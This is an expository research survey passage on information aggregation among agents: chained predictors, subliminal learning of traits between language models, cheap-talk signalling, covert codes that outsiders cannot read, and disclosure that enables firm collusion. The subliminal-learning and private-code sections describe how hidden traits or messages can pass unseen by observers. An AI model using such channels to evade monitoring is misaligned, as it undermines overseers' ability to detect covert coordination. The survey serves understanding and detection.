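In the worst case, all the features share a large common part, and the useful signal lies in the small differences between them, so each agent removes little of the remaining error. The fixed level that Bateni and colleagues prove is very low, about 0.00008 for an outcome whose variance is between 1 and 2, so the result is more informative about scaling than about the size of the error. They also had to design a different distribution for each length of chain. For any one distribution, the error falls by at least a constant factor with every M agents, although that factor can be close to 1. Kearns and colleagues saw the error fall quickly with depth on two real datasets.

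Adding more agents side by side cannot make up for a lack of depth. Take independent variables z₁, z₂ and z₃, each with variance 1, and let the features be z₁, z₂ − z₁ and z₃ − z₂. The features add up to z₃, which is the outcome. Suppose any number of agents with one feature each report to a single hub, which also has one feature. Neither of the first two features helps predict the outcome on its own, so agents with one of them report 0. The hub's squared error is then at least 1/3, while always guessing 0 gives an error of 1 and a learner with all three features has no error.

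*Optimal Networks for Agentic Information Aggregation* (Bateni, Hajiaghayi and colleagues, 2026) covers the case where a designer chooses which feature each agent gets and whose predictions it sees. Each agent gets one feature, and there are d ≥ 3 features in total. The table shows what is needed to match the best linear model of all the features exactly, for every distribution.

| Predictions each agent receives | Designer knows the distribution | Network fixed in advance |
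| --- | --- | --- |
| One | No finite depth is enough | No finite depth is enough |
| Two | Depth on the order of d | Depth on the order of d log d |
| Three | Depth d | Depth on the order of d log d |

With one incoming prediction per agent, even a designer who knows the distribution can guarantee only that excess error falls in proportion to 1/D. With two, the last agent can predict exactly as well as if everyone had shared their raw data, though it receives only those two predictions and one feature. This requires about d² agents times a very large constant. Anyone who wants to limit what an agent can learn from others should therefore consider how many predictions it receives and what those predictions are based on, as well as whether it has access to the data.

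### Training on each other's predictions

Agents can also train on published predictions. In *Collaborative Learning via Prediction Consensus* (Fan, Mendler-Dünner and Jaggi, 2023), each agent has its own private labelled images, and all agents share a set of unlabelled images. In every round, each agent publishes its predictions for the shared images. It then uses a weighted average of everyone's predictions as provisional labels for those images, and trains on its own data with a penalty for departing from those labels.

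The weights measure trust, and an agent gives more weight to others whose predictions resemble its own, particularly on images where it is confident. This is DeGroot's averaging model with weights that change as the agents learn. The main experiments ran for 50 rounds, and the agents trained alone for the first five before collaborating. In some experiments, ten agents divided up CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100, collections of small photographs in 10 and 100 classes. In others, six agents had images of skin lesions from different hospitals. Fan and colleagues repeated each experiment three times and measured the average accuracy on the shared images.

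| Images | Alone | Equal weights | Trust weights | Equal weights, some agents with bad labels | Trust weights, some agents with bad labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | 47.5% | 61.8% | 61.2% | 59.6% | 60.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 17.8% | 31.1% | 30.8% | 28.5% | 30.6% |
| Skin lesions | 24.8% | 29.0% | 29.1% | 24.7% | 26.9% |

Most of the gain came simply from exchanging predictions. Trust weights made little difference unless some agents had bad data. For CIFAR, that meant two agents whose training labels were all wrong, and the accuracies in the last two columns exclude them. The networks were small, so the absolute accuracies are a poor guide to current models. On CIFAR-10, exchanging predictions also beat four methods in which agents share model parameters or updates to them, the best of which reached 57.8%.

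Models that agree on the shared images can still differ from one another. In a simpler test with curves instead of images, three agents came to agree on the shared points but made different predictions elsewhere. An observer who saw only the published predictions could not have known how the agents would behave on new cases.

The published predictions can also reveal something about the private images, because models partly memorise their training data and are often more confident about examples they trained on. Suppose a model is very confident about 60% of its training images but only 30% of similar new ones. If a listener starts with a 50% estimate that a particular image was in the training set, then finds the model very confident about it, the estimate should rise to 0.6/(0.6 + 0.3), or 67%. That is weak evidence about one image, but a listener can ask about many images over many rounds.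 Fan and colleagues acknowledge that more rounds increase both accuracy and disclosure, and suggest differential privacy as a remedy.

### Subliminal learning

A model's outputs can carry traces of its instructions or habits, even when the outputs seem unrelated to them. Cloud and colleagues demonstrated this effect, which they called subliminal learning, in 2025. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes their set-up. The researchers instruct a "teacher" model to be obsessed with cats, for example, and have it continue sequences of numbers such as "845, 778, 982". They then train a "student" model on the numbers alone, with no mention of cats. When asked for its favourite animal, the student sometimes answers with a cat. Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, and also in the open model Qwen2.5-7B.

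*Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) later confirmed the effect in tests on Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma3-4B and Ministral-8B. Some traits passed to the student more strongly than others, and the effect was nearly absent in one of the models. It also appeared in a task without numbers, and it grew stronger as the range of possible answers shrank. The original experiments cannot be repeated directly because OpenAI no longer offers the training service they mainly used.

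Researchers disagree about why it happens. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that the teacher's instruction shifts its choice of numbers in an essentially arbitrary way, unrelated to meaning. The student can recover the trait from the shift only if it processes text in the same way, which on this account requires both models to have started training from the same random weights. This requirement resembles the assumption that agents know each other's partitions. The account would also explain why shuffling the numbers in the teacher's answers removes the effect.

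But there is direct evidence that a shared starting point isn't necessary, though it might still make transfer easier. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) compared versions of Pythia, a family of small research models, that differed in their starting numbers, the order of their training data, or both. Traits passed between them in every case. The researchers trained their own versions after finding that a set of published Pythia models, supposedly made from different starting numbers, had used the same ones. Traits also passed in both directions between Pythia-160M and OLMo-1B, which have different architectures but divide text into similar units. Across pairs of different models, including Qwen2.5 with Qwen3, transfer occurred in 26 of 30.

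There is a similar dispute about the training method. Most of these students learn through LoRA, which leaves the original model unchanged and trains a small set of added numbers. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the effect to this method. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) suggests instead that LoRA may be why transfer so often fails. In its experiments, two students from the Llama-3 family hardly changed after training on a teacher's data. Yet the SALVE method, which searches for a text that would explain the data, approximately recovered the teacher's instruction from the same kind of data.

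The data had therefore leaked the instruction even though the students had not picked it up. Ordinary training may be a poor way of recovering it. If a student's behaviour does not change after training on a model's outputs, those outputs may still contain hidden information.

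## When agents choose what to announce

The doctor and the model both wanted an accurate forecast, so neither had a reason to mislead the other. Now suppose Ann makes a product and Bob stocks it. Ann knows what demand will be and wants Bob to order slightly more than that. She can tell him any figure. Game theorists call a message cheap talk if it doesn't bind anyone or directly change anyone's payoff. Bob knows what Ann wants and will interpret her figure accordingly, which limits what she can credibly tell him.

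### Why exaggeration leads to vagueness

The standard model comes from *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982). In its best-known version, demand is a number x that is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. Ann sees x and sends a message, and Bob then chooses an order y. Their payoffs are

Bob: −(y − x)²

Ann: −(y − x − b)²

Bob wants his order to match demand, while Ann wants it to exceed demand by b, her bias. Suppose b is 0.1. If Bob took Ann's figures at face value, she would add 0.1 to each. If he subtracted 0.1 to compensate, she would add 0.2, so Bob can't trust any exact figure from her, however he corrects it.

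Ann can still be believed if she says only "low" or "high", with the line between them at 0.3. Bob responds with the middle of the range, ordering 0.15 after "low" and 0.65 after "high". When demand is exactly 0.3, Ann would like an order of 0.4, which is 0.25 away from both. When demand is lower she prefers 0.15, and when it is higher she prefers 0.65, so she has no reason to lie. In general, the line a must satisfy

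a + b = ½ · [ a/2 + (a + 1)/2 ], which gives a = ½ − 2b

A third message would not work. By the same calculation, each interval must be 4b (here 0.4) longer than the one below it, so three intervals would need a total length of more than 1.2. With a bias of 0.05 there is room for three intervals, and with a bias of 0.25 or more there is room for only one, so Bob learns nothing from Ann's messages. Crawford and Sobel proved that equilibrium messages always have this form, in which the sender in effect reports only the interval that contains x. (Kono and Kandori (2021), in their *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, repaired the proof that such equilibria exist.) There is also always a "babbling" equilibrium, in which Bob ignores Ann, so she has no reason to say anything informative.

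Ann's "low" or "high" leaks 0.88 bits about x, while an honest figure rounded to the nearest percent would leak about 6.7. Her bias hurts them both. Bob corrects for it, so he doesn't order too much on average, and her vagueness only makes his orders less accurate. Ann's average loss is 0.041, but would be 0.01 if she could commit to honesty.

Announcements can convey more information if lying lowers the sender's payoff. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2009) adds this penalty to the model, and a sender who wants the receiver to choose higher actions can then reveal the exact value of x when x is low.

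### Signals whose meaning comes from use

Ann and Bob could swap the words "low" and "high" and the exchange would go just as before. The philosopher David Lewis studied such conventions in 1969 with what he called signalling games. In these games, a sender sees a state and sends a signal, a receiver acts on the signal alone, and any convention that both follow is an equilibrium, according to the summary in *Detecting Covert Collusion between AI Agents through Partner-Outsider Positive Listening* (2026). *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) instead reserves "signalling" for messages that are credible because they are costly.

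Suppose Ann sees whether a parcel is going north or south and can show Bob a red or green light. Both gain if he puts the parcel in the right van. Red can mean north and green south, or the other way round, and both codes work perfectly.

Agents can settle on a code by trial and error. In *Successful Misunderstandings* (2025), senders keep a running total of the reward that each signal has brought in each state, and receivers keep a total for each action after each signal. Both then favour choices that have brought high rewards. If Ann happens to show red for a northbound parcel and Bob loads the north van, each becomes more likely to repeat that choice. Ann's totals link red to a destination while Bob's link it to a van, so they can coordinate without interpreting the signal the same way.

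### Testing whether anyone listens

In *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019) used reinforcement learning, in which programs learn from rewards, to train pairs of neural networks to play games where their interests partly overlapped. In each round, both agents saw both players' payoffs, sent each other one symbol that had no direct effect on those payoffs, and then acted at the same time. Each player had two, four or eight actions, depending on the game.

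When the payoffs stayed the same from round to round, the agents never learned to communicate. When the payoffs changed every round, the symbol an agent sent came to predict that agent's next action, so the agents appeared to be announcing their plans. The mutual information between symbol and action was 0.20 in the smallest games and 0.54 in the largest.

Lowe and colleagues then tested whether the symbols affected the listener by holding the game fixed, changing the symbol, and measuring how far the listener's choice of action shifted. In 89% of the smallest games and 99.9% of the largest, this measure was within 2% of the value it takes when symbols have no effect. They also trained new agents who heard a random symbol in place of the one their partner had sent. The symbols sent still predicted the senders' own actions about as well as before, even though the listeners never received them.

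This happened because the same internal layers of the network produced both the action and the symbol, so the symbol accidentally carried some information about the action. With separate networks, the mutual information in the largest games fell to 0.02. The listeners gained little from the symbols anyway, because they could predict the other agent's action almost as well from the payoffs alone.

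Agents do learn to listen when a task requires it. In *Auditability Is Not One Property* (2026), the receiver had to find a target that only the sender could see. It was right 99.9% of the time with the true symbol, 50.3% with shuffled symbols and 50% with none. But the earlier result shows that an agent's messages can leak its plans to an observer even when its partner ignores the messages, so a match between messages and actions is weak evidence that two agents are communicating.

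### A sender that learns to exaggerate

Ann could both learn from rewards and be biased. *The Algorithmic Advantage* (Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen, 2026) studies this case by making the sender in Crawford and Sobel's model a learning program and limiting x to a set of evenly spaced values. The program represents advisers such as a rental platform that suggests prices to hosts. It estimates the reward from each message for each value of x, usually sends the message with the highest estimate, and occasionally tries others. The receiver always knows how the program currently chooses messages and responds as well as possible.

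Calvano and colleagues proved that with any bias the program's behavior never settles, so it cannot learn Crawford and Sobel's intervals. In simulations, it sent the same message for all values above some threshold. Below the threshold, almost every value had its own message, but the meanings kept changing. The program would start to use the message for the next value up, the receiver would work out what the message now meant, and the program would exaggerate again. The program and the receiver both did better than in the best of Crawford and Sobel's equilibria, because the receiver could nearly always tell what the messages currently meant. A listener who knew only outdated meanings would do worse than the receiver.

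With no bias, the program became highly informative even if it started by babbling. With 21 possible values of x, it always gave the receiver at least 98% of the benefit of knowing x exactly. (The two intervals in Ann and Bob's example give 63%.) It never became completely honest, because its experiments made the receiver cautious, which rewarded exaggeration.

### When talk has to carry evidence forward

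In these models x is new each time. *Communication and Learning* (Anderlini, Gerardi and Lagunoff, 2011) considers a truth that stays the same while agents keep collecting evidence about it. It shows that the agents do not eventually find the truth if they have to rely on cheap talk and their interests differ at all.

We can picture a series of managers who each run the same project for one period. The project is either worthwhile (state 1) or not (state 0). Each manager chooses how much effort to put in, sees a private clue that is right with probability p, and then sends a message to her successors. Effort is an extra burden on her, so if she believes with probability x that the project is worthwhile, she puts in x − β. She doesn't bear her successors' burden, so she would like them to put in the full x.

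Suppose that p is 0.75, β is 0.1, and the first manager starts at 1/2. After three more yeses than noes, the shared belief is 0.96. The next manager sees a no, which lowers her own belief to 0.90. If she reports it honestly, her successor will put in 0.80. If she claims to have seen a yes, her successor will believe 0.99 and put in 0.89, which is much closer to the 0.90 she wants. Looking one period ahead, she will report a no honestly only if

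x₁ − x₀ ≥ 2β

where x₁ and x₀ are the beliefs after a yes and after a no. At the start this gap is 0.5 and honesty is easy. As the managers approach certainty, one clue changes their beliefs less and less, so the condition must eventually fail.

Patient managers also care about what happens after the next period, and later managers might respond in ways that make lying unattractive. Anderlini and colleagues proved that such responses can't produce full learning, however patient the managers are and however small their bias. If every message is public, there are beliefs beyond which further messages convey no information.

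Public messages can be worse than private ones. If each manager hears only her immediate predecessor and β is less than p − ½, sufficiently patient managers can come as close to the truth as we like. If everyone hears every message and p is below about 0.586, they cannot. With p = 0.55 and β = 0.04, for example, only private messages work. Managers using private messages count clues over a long trial period and from then on pass along only what the majority of those clues indicated. A lie about the majority would move all later efforts from nearly full to nearly zero or the reverse, which is more than any manager wants. Crawford and Sobel's wide intervals likewise work by leaving no room for small exaggerations. A public record reveals the exact count, which makes small exaggerations possible again. A mediator who collects all the clues privately and gives each manager only a recommended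 effort also makes full learning possible if β is less than p − ½.

Repetition helps more when the same two people keep meeting, because they can threaten to withdraw Bob's trust or Ann's information. According to *Renegotiation-Proof Cheap Talk* (2025), these threats can make the best outcome for a patient receiver independent of the sender's bias. But after a lie, both may prefer to skip the punishment and start again. If only threats they would still carry out count, a larger bias hurts the receiver again, though he always does better than under babbling.

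### Evidence that agents can hide but not forge

Agents may instead pass on evidence that others can verify, such as documents, which they can withhold but not falsify. In *Selective Disclosure in Overlapping Generations*, Antić and Pei (2026) study managers who pass a file of past cases to new recruits. Every manager wants the recruits to believe that hard work is worthwhile. She can add a case of her own and remove any she inherited. Sometimes the whole file is lost, and recruits can't see when the cases happened.

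Take three kinds of case with these chances:

| Case | If hard work pays | If it does not | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Great success | 30% | 10% | 3 |
| Modest success | 30% | 20% | 1.5 |
| Failure | 40% | 70% | 0.57 |

Suppose every manager sees one case, and managers pass on all successes and hide all failures. Another success in the file is good news in itself, but it also suggests a longer series of managers, who had more opportunities to hide failures. If a file reaches the next recruit with probability δ, an extra modest success multiplies the odds that hard work pays by

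1.5 × (1 − 0.7δ) / (1 − 0.4δ)

The fraction accounts for failures that may be missing between successes. For δ = 0.75 the result is 1.02, so the modest success is just worth including. For δ = 0.9 it is 0.87, so a manager would do better to leave the case out. Managers therefore disclose more selectively when transmission is more reliable.

In Antić and Pei's general result, what matters is the average number of cases that managers have seen since the file was last lost,

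δp / (1 − δ)

where p is now the chance that a manager sees a case. Each kind of case has a cutoff, and managers stop passing it on once this number reaches the cutoff. For modest successes the cutoff is 3.33, which corresponds to δ ≈ 0.77 when p is 1. Only the most favourable kind of case has no cutoff. The result covers equilibria in which nobody hides a stronger case while showing a weaker one. There are others, in which recruits distrust any unexpected case, however good.

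An earlier model by Ronald Dye gives the opposite result. In his model, the sender has at most one piece of evidence, so showing it proves that nothing else is hidden. The more likely the sender is to have evidence, the more suspicious silence looks, and the more the sender discloses.

Better transmission still gives recruits more information in total, at least in the most informative equilibrium with a fixed standard for what to include. But even when files are almost never lost, recruits never learn the truth for certain, because a thick file of great successes may mean that hard work pays or just that the file is old.

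Forcing agents to disclose something doesn't always help. In *Keeping in the Dark with Hard Evidence* (Bird and Frug, 2025), a bureaucrat sees two clues in every period about which of two reforms is right, and must show a politician exactly one. If each clue is right with probability 0.8, both favour the right reform 64% of the time, so he has to show a clue favouring it at least that often. The politician will eventually notice which reform the clues favour more often. If each clue is right with probability 0.6, both favour the right reform only 36% of the time, and he can show clues favouring each reform equally often, whichever is right. To do this, he first has to learn something himself. In Bird and Frug's example, he shows one of the two clues at random for seven periods, and can then stop the politician from learning anything more. If she insists on 95% confidence before acting, she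 never acts, even though she keeps receiving genuine evidence.

### Using public talk to fix a plan

Public talk can coordinate agents without revealing any private information. Suppose Ann and Bob are contractors who can each bid for one job a week. Preparing a bid is costly, and if both bid they compete away the profit. Their earnings, with Ann's first, are as follows:

| | Bob bids | Bob stays out |
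| --- | --- | --- |
| Ann bids | −1, −1 | 4, 0 |
| Ann stays out | 0, 4 | 0, 0 |

If they cannot coordinate and both follow the same rule, each bids with probability 0.8 in equilibrium and earns nothing on average. If they instead watch a public coin toss every week, with Ann bidding only on heads and Bob only on tails, each earns 2 a week on average. Neither gains by deviating, because the one whose turn it is would give up 4 by staying out, and the other would lose 1 by bidding. This is a correlated equilibrium, in which agents base their actions on a shared random draw and none gains by deviating while the others follow the plan.

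Ann and Bob can choose who bids without a coin by each announcing a 0 or a 1 at the same moment. Ann bids if the digits match, and Bob bids if they differ. If either picks a digit at random, the chance of a match is one half whatever the other does, so neither can tilt the result. Game theorists call this a jointly controlled lottery, and cheap talk is enough to run it. The digits leak nothing about either contractor's costs, and the two may learn nothing about each other, but the customer now receives only one bid.

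A shared draw helps only if each agent wants to follow the plan once the draw is known. The two sellers in the earlier example would ignore the coin, because each earned more by cutting its price whatever the other did. They would still need a threat of punishment to keep prices high. With a public draw, agents can only switch between plans that are each stable without it. A mediator who advises each agent privately can sometimes make other plans stable.

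### Choosing who learns

What Ann can credibly say depends on who is listening. Suppose she has two retailers and cares equally about both, with a bias of 0 towards Bob and 0.2 towards Carol. In private, she can tell Bob x exactly, but she can credibly tell Carol only whether x is above or below 0.1. If she makes a public announcement, both retailers hear the same message and place the same order, so her incentives are the same as if she had a single listener and a bias of 0.1. She can then credibly say only whether x is above or below 0.3.

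Bob therefore learns much less when Carol is listening. Carol learns more, getting 63% of the benefit of knowing x exactly, compared with 27% from a private message. Ann can talk honestly to a mixed audience only to the extent that her biases towards the listeners cancel out. When they don't, she has a reason to look for messages that Bob can understand but Carol can't.

A private convention gives Bob an advantage over an outsider for a while. If the outsider thinks red is equally likely to mean north or south, she learns nothing about the parcel from Ann's first red light, while Bob learns the full bit. But once the outsider sees which van Bob loads, she knows the whole code and can read every later light. This is harder if she can't observe what Bob does, or if the meanings keep changing. Agents who adapt to each other can drift away from a shared language even when they have nothing to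 hide, and an outsider trying to learn the new meanings may never catch up.

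## How published information can help firms collude

Firms that want to keep prices high can use published information to choose a target, such as a price or a level of output, and to check whether a rival has departed from it. They can also publicly announce their intentions, so that rivals can respond before anyone has lost a sale. One publication may serve all three purposes. An airline that tells investors it will add no seats next quarter suggests a target and announces a plan, and its next schedule shows whether it followed the plan.

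### Why a firm would keep its price high

Suppose n firms sell the same product and customers buy from the cheapest. At the collusive price the industry earns Π in every period, and each firm gets Π/n. A firm that shaves its price slightly takes the whole market and earns almost Π, once. The others then cut their prices to cost, and from then on nobody makes a profit. Let δ, the discount factor, be the value today of one unit of profit next period. A firm keeps to the high price if

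(Π/n) · 1/(1 − δ) ≥ Π, which simplifies to δ ≥ (n − 1)/n

Two firms need a δ of at least 0.5, five need 0.8, and ten need 0.9. The profit Π cancels out, so if firms can sustain one collusive price, they can sustain any price between cost and the monopoly price. They can also compete, so they need a way to settle on one of these outcomes.

The condition assumes that rivals notice undercutting after one period. If they need k periods, the undercutter takes the whole market k times before the punishment starts, and the condition becomes

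δᵏ ≥ (n − 1)/n

With a δ of 0.9, two firms can tolerate a delay of six periods, but five firms can tolerate only two periods. A firm that lost every customer would notice at once, but if a rival gives secret discounts on a few large orders, the lost sales may look like bad luck. The economist George Stigler argued in 1964 that collusion tends to break down when firms cannot see what their rivals really charge.

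### When firms know too much about demand

More information can also make collusion harder. Rotemberg and Saloner (1984), in *A Supergame-Theoretic Model of Business Cycles and Price Wars During Booms*, study firms that all observe current demand before they set their prices. Undercutting is most profitable when demand is high. The punishment is no worse at such times, because it consists of losing future profits, and in their model today's demand does not predict tomorrow's. If the industry expects to earn V per period on average in future, the most it can earn today without tempting anyone to undercut is

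δV / ((1 − δ)(n − 1))

In a boom, the monopoly profit may exceed this limit. The firms then lower their price together until undercutting is no longer worthwhile.

For example, suppose customers buy s − p units at price p, production costs nothing, and s is equally likely to lie anywhere between 1 and 2. A monopolist would charge s/2. Two firms with a δ of about 0.58 can charge the same as a monopolist until s reaches 1.76, where the price is 0.88. As s rises further, their price falls, reaching 0.53 when s is 2. A monopolist would then charge 1.00.

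Rotemberg and Saloner found support for this pattern in American railroads in the 1880s, carmakers in the 1950s and cement, whose price tended to fall when the economy grew. Later tests have mostly supported a rival theory by Edward Green and Robert Porter, in which firms cannot observe one another's prices and start a price war when sales unexpectedly drop, so prices are low after weak demand.

Some cartels have deliberately limited what their members learn. At meetings of a European graphite cartel, representatives passed round a calculator and each secretly added their own sales to the total. Each firm could then work out its own market share, but not that of any one rival. *Maintaining Privacy in Cartels* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2017) shows that such privacy can raise profits, for instance when each firm is supposed to stay in its home market. This is plausibly because a firm that knows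 less about a rival's market is less able to tell when entering it would be profitable.

### An intermediary that hides the booms

*Collusion with Optimal Information Disclosure* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2026) studies markets where only an intermediary, such as the supplier of a pricing program, observes demand. In the paper's main model, an intermediary that wants to maximise the firms' joint profit should tell them the exact level of demand if it is below some cutoff, and otherwise only that it is above the cutoff. Either way, the intermediary recommends the price that a monopolist given the same information would choose.

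In the example above, the best cutoff for two firms with a δ of about 0.58 is 1.6. With this cutoff, firms that hear "high" know only that s is between 1.6 and 2. The average of s in that range is 1.8, so the recommended price is 0.90.

| Demand s | Monopoly price | Price if firms see demand | Price if the intermediary pools high demand |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 1.7 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
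| 1.9 | 0.95 | 0.59 | 0.90 |
| 2.0 | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.90 |

After hearing "high", each firm expects to earn 0.405 from its half of the market. By undercutting, it could gain the other 0.405 now, but it would lose future profits worth the same amount, so it has no reason to undercut. If it knew that s was 2, it would expect to gain 0.495 by undercutting, so it would undercut.

When s is 1.7, the firms charge 0.90 even though a monopolist would charge 0.85, so they lose a little profit. But the intermediary has to include such cases under "high" to keep average demand down to 1.8. Otherwise it could not sustain a price of 0.90 in the biggest booms.

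Consumers lose far more than the firms gain. Compared with letting both firms see demand, pooling in this example raises average profit by about 4.5% and reduces consumer surplus, the difference between what buyers are willing to pay and what they actually pay, by about 22%.

In earlier models, better demand forecasts sometimes helped consumers by leading colluding firms to cut prices in booms. Those models assumed that the firms received the whole forecast. An intermediary removes this benefit if it can withhold information that would make collusion harder. A more accurate algorithm then makes consumers worse off if the unknown quantity is the level of demand, as in the example. It makes them better off if the unknown quantity is the firms' common cost and the firms are able to collude.

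The pooling result depends on the kind of market. In their main model, Sugaya and Wolitzky assume that the firms sell identical products, that every firm uses the intermediary, and that all firms hear the same message. In the March 2026 version of the paper, they find that the intermediary should reveal everything in a standard model of differentiated products. In the January version, they had concluded that it should generally pool intermediate levels of demand. The theory therefore gives less guidance about differentiated products, such as apartments or hotel rooms, than about more uniform ones, such as cement.

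If high demand tends to persist, the intermediary in the main model reveals more after a period of weak demand, when firms expect to gain less from undercutting. Bertomeu, Evans and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about firms that share information directly in *Tacit Collusion and Voluntary Disclosure*. In their model, tacitly colluding firms are more likely to share information when demand is low. They apply the model to 31 years of monthly production forecasts from US carmakers.

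### Published prices that exposed secret discounts

Danish suppliers of ready-mixed concrete used to post list prices and then give each customer a confidential discount. In October 1993, Denmark's Competition Council decided to publish the prices that individual plants actually charged, hoping that builders would shop around. *Government-Assisted Oligopoly Coordination?* (Albaek, Møllgaard and Overgaard, 1997) found that prices rose instead.

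The Council collected invoices from 18 plants in three regions. For two grades of concrete, it published each plant's list price, its average price and the average of its five lowest prices. Between January and October 1994, the average price of these grades rose by 19%, while consumer prices rose by about 2%.

The timing is clearest around the city of Aarhus, where the four plants in the study had most of the market. The Council released the January prices on 8 April and the April prices on 5 July. Between April and July, the plants' prices rose by 20–25%. Prices had varied by up to 30% around the average early in the period, but by the end they varied by only 2–4%, and the largest discounts had disappeared. Prices rose much less in Copenhagen, where the Council published figures for only half the plants, and in Northern Jutland, where the plants were too far apart to compete much. We would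 expect this pattern if publication caused the increase.

A building boom or higher costs probably don't explain the price increase. Danish concrete production grew by almost 20% in 1994 but remained below its 1991 level. Plants used only about 41% of their capacity in 1987, when production was more than 50% higher than in 1994, so a capacity shortage in 1994 is unlikely. Wages and energy prices hardly changed, and cement became cheaper.

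Albaek and colleagues had no prices from before January 1994 and none from regions where the Council published nothing. They therefore could not check whether prices had started unusually low after a recession in construction, or whether prices had also risen elsewhere. Even so, it is hard to explain why two large producers with plants two kilometres apart would both raise prices by 25% within months while their costs were flat or falling.

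The suppliers' own trade association could not easily have provided the same service, because a firm that gives secret discounts has a reason to lie about them. The Council worked from invoices instead. It stopped publishing in December 1996, after concluding that the gap between list prices and actual prices had narrowed only because actual prices had risen. Albaek and colleagues also cite two studies that concluded that American rail freight rates rose after Congress required railroads to disclose the terms of individual contracts.

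### Airlines that announced their plans to investors

Airlines can see each other's list fares but not the fares passengers pay, and they learn about each other's capacity changes only after a delay. Recent theory suggests that in such markets even cheap talk can help sustain collusion, because firms can check each other's statements against their own observations. In *Coordinated Capacity Reductions and Public Communication in the Airline Industry*, Aryal, Ciliberto and Leyden (2021) tested whether US airlines used earnings calls this way. These are quarterly conference calls in which executives discuss results with financial analysts, and anyone can read the transcripts.

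They looked for the phrase "capacity discipline", which in the lawsuits that prompted the study meant limiting seats even when demand was growing. Executives sometimes expressed the idea in other words. In 2008, Alaska Airlines said that fuel prices called for every carrier to cut capacity, that it would begin some cuts itself, and that it could reverse them if it lost ground. Rivals could learn from this what Alaska thought they should do, what it planned to do, and what might make it change course.

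Aryal and colleagues collected 520 call transcripts from 11 airlines, covering late 2002 to 2016. They searched for the phrase "capacity discipline" and read 248 further transcripts that mentioned capacity together with demand or GDP. Legacy carriers, the older network airlines, discussed capacity discipline in 41% of their calls, compared with 7% for Southwest.

They then compared the number of seats each airline offered on each route, month by month. They counted a route as having communication if at least two legacy carriers flew it and all of those carriers had discussed capacity discipline in their latest calls. Because each airline makes one set of statements per quarter but faces different rivals on different routes, the researchers could control for any change an airline made across its whole network in that quarter. They also controlled for lasting differences between routes and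 for trends at each airport.

On routes with communication, airlines offered 2.0% fewer seats. With a stricter control for which airlines were competing, the reduction was 1.5%. Average fares were about 0.6% higher, though the margin of error on that estimate just includes zero.

The innocent explanation is that airlines expected weak demand, told investors they would cut seats, and did so. In that case they should also have cut seats when their rivals said nothing. Aryal and colleagues checked several such situations:

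| Who had discussed capacity discipline | Change in seats |
| --- | --- |
| Every legacy carrier on the route | −2.0% |
| Only the airline itself | +1.7% |
| The only airline on the route | +0.3% to +2.6% |
| All but one of the legacy carriers | −0.2% |
| All its legacy rivals, but not the airline itself | −0.1% |

The last two figures are too small to distinguish from zero. The last is also evidence against the idea that airlines were simply learning about demand from each other, because an airline could learn from its rivals' calls whether or not it had spoken itself.

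This is good evidence that joint statements and joint cuts went together, but some results are harder to explain by collusion. On routes that legacy carriers shared with low-cost airlines, the low-cost airlines, which the study did not count as taking part, cut their seats by 3.4%, more than the legacy carriers did. If the legacy carriers were holding back seats, we would expect outsiders to add some. Weak demand on those routes would explain cuts by both groups. The researchers also tested whether the following month's communication was related to current seats, which it should not be if their method works. They found a small but statistically significant relationship in the opposite direction from the main result.

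### Learning to coordinate through prices

Firms can communicate through prices without making any statements. Aryal and colleagues cite a 2019 study by David Byrne and Nicolas de Roos, which documents how petrol retailers in Australia used a price transparency programme called Fuelwatch to start and sustain collusion. Under the programme, stations in Perth report the next day's price and keep to it for 24 hours, and the government publishes all the prices.

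Byrne and de Roos used 15 years of prices from every station. They describe how, over about three years, the leading retailers, especially BP, experimented with price changes until rivals recognised a pattern and followed it. Eventually, prices jumped on the same day each week and then fell in small, regular steps, and retailers' margins grew. The retailers could see every response within a day, so a firm that led an increase soon knew whether to withdraw it. The slow transition suggests that transparency alone was not enough, because the retailers had been able to see each other's prices for years before they settled on the new pattern.

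Joseph Harrington, Roberto Hernán González and Praveen Kujal compared price announcements with open discussion in a laboratory experiment where participants played competing sellers. Some could only make non-binding price announcements, while others could exchange any written messages. Announcements led to coordination on high prices only when there were two sellers and they were identical. When the sellers differed, announcements still raised prices, but there was little sign that sellers were following a common plan. Open discussion produced high prices whether or not the sellers were identical. Identical sellers probably coordinate more easily through announcements because they have an obvious price to agree on, while sellers with different costs have to negotiate.

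### Good reasons to publish

In *Information Exchange, Market Transparency and Dynamic Oligopoly*, Overgaard and Møllgaard (2007) weigh the risk of collusion against two benefits of sharing information: firms can plan production better, and buyers can make better choices. The Danish Council was counting on the second benefit, which is real where many buyers would otherwise overpay. Investors also need to know what a company plans to do, so financial regulators encourage openness that competition authorities may distrust.

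Aryal and colleagues looked for one such benefit. Airlines that cut seats might have spread their departures more evenly through the day, which would have suited some passengers and eased congestion at busy airports. The researchers found no evidence that the airlines did this.

Firms also seem to change what they disclose when secret collusion becomes riskier. Bourveau, She and Žaldokas (2016), in *Naughty Firms, Noisy Disclosure*, found that US firms facing a greater risk from price-fixing began to publish more detail about their customers, contracts and products, but disclosed less about their competitive environment, which might have interested the authorities. Pawliczek, Skinner and Zechman (2019), in *Facilitating Tacit Collusion through Voluntary Disclosure*, found that firms that share investors with their competitors, and so have less reason to compete, tended to make more voluntary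 disclosures. Both patterns are consistent with firms communicating with each other through public documents, but the same documents inform investors, and neither pattern shows whom the firms meant to inform.

Whether published information helps buyers or sellers can depend on how detailed it is. The Danish figures named each plant and reported its lowest prices, so rivals could see exactly who was discounting and by how much. A regional average would still have given builders a figure to bargain with, but suppliers would have found it much harder to identify the discounter.

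### Public statements and shared algorithms before the law

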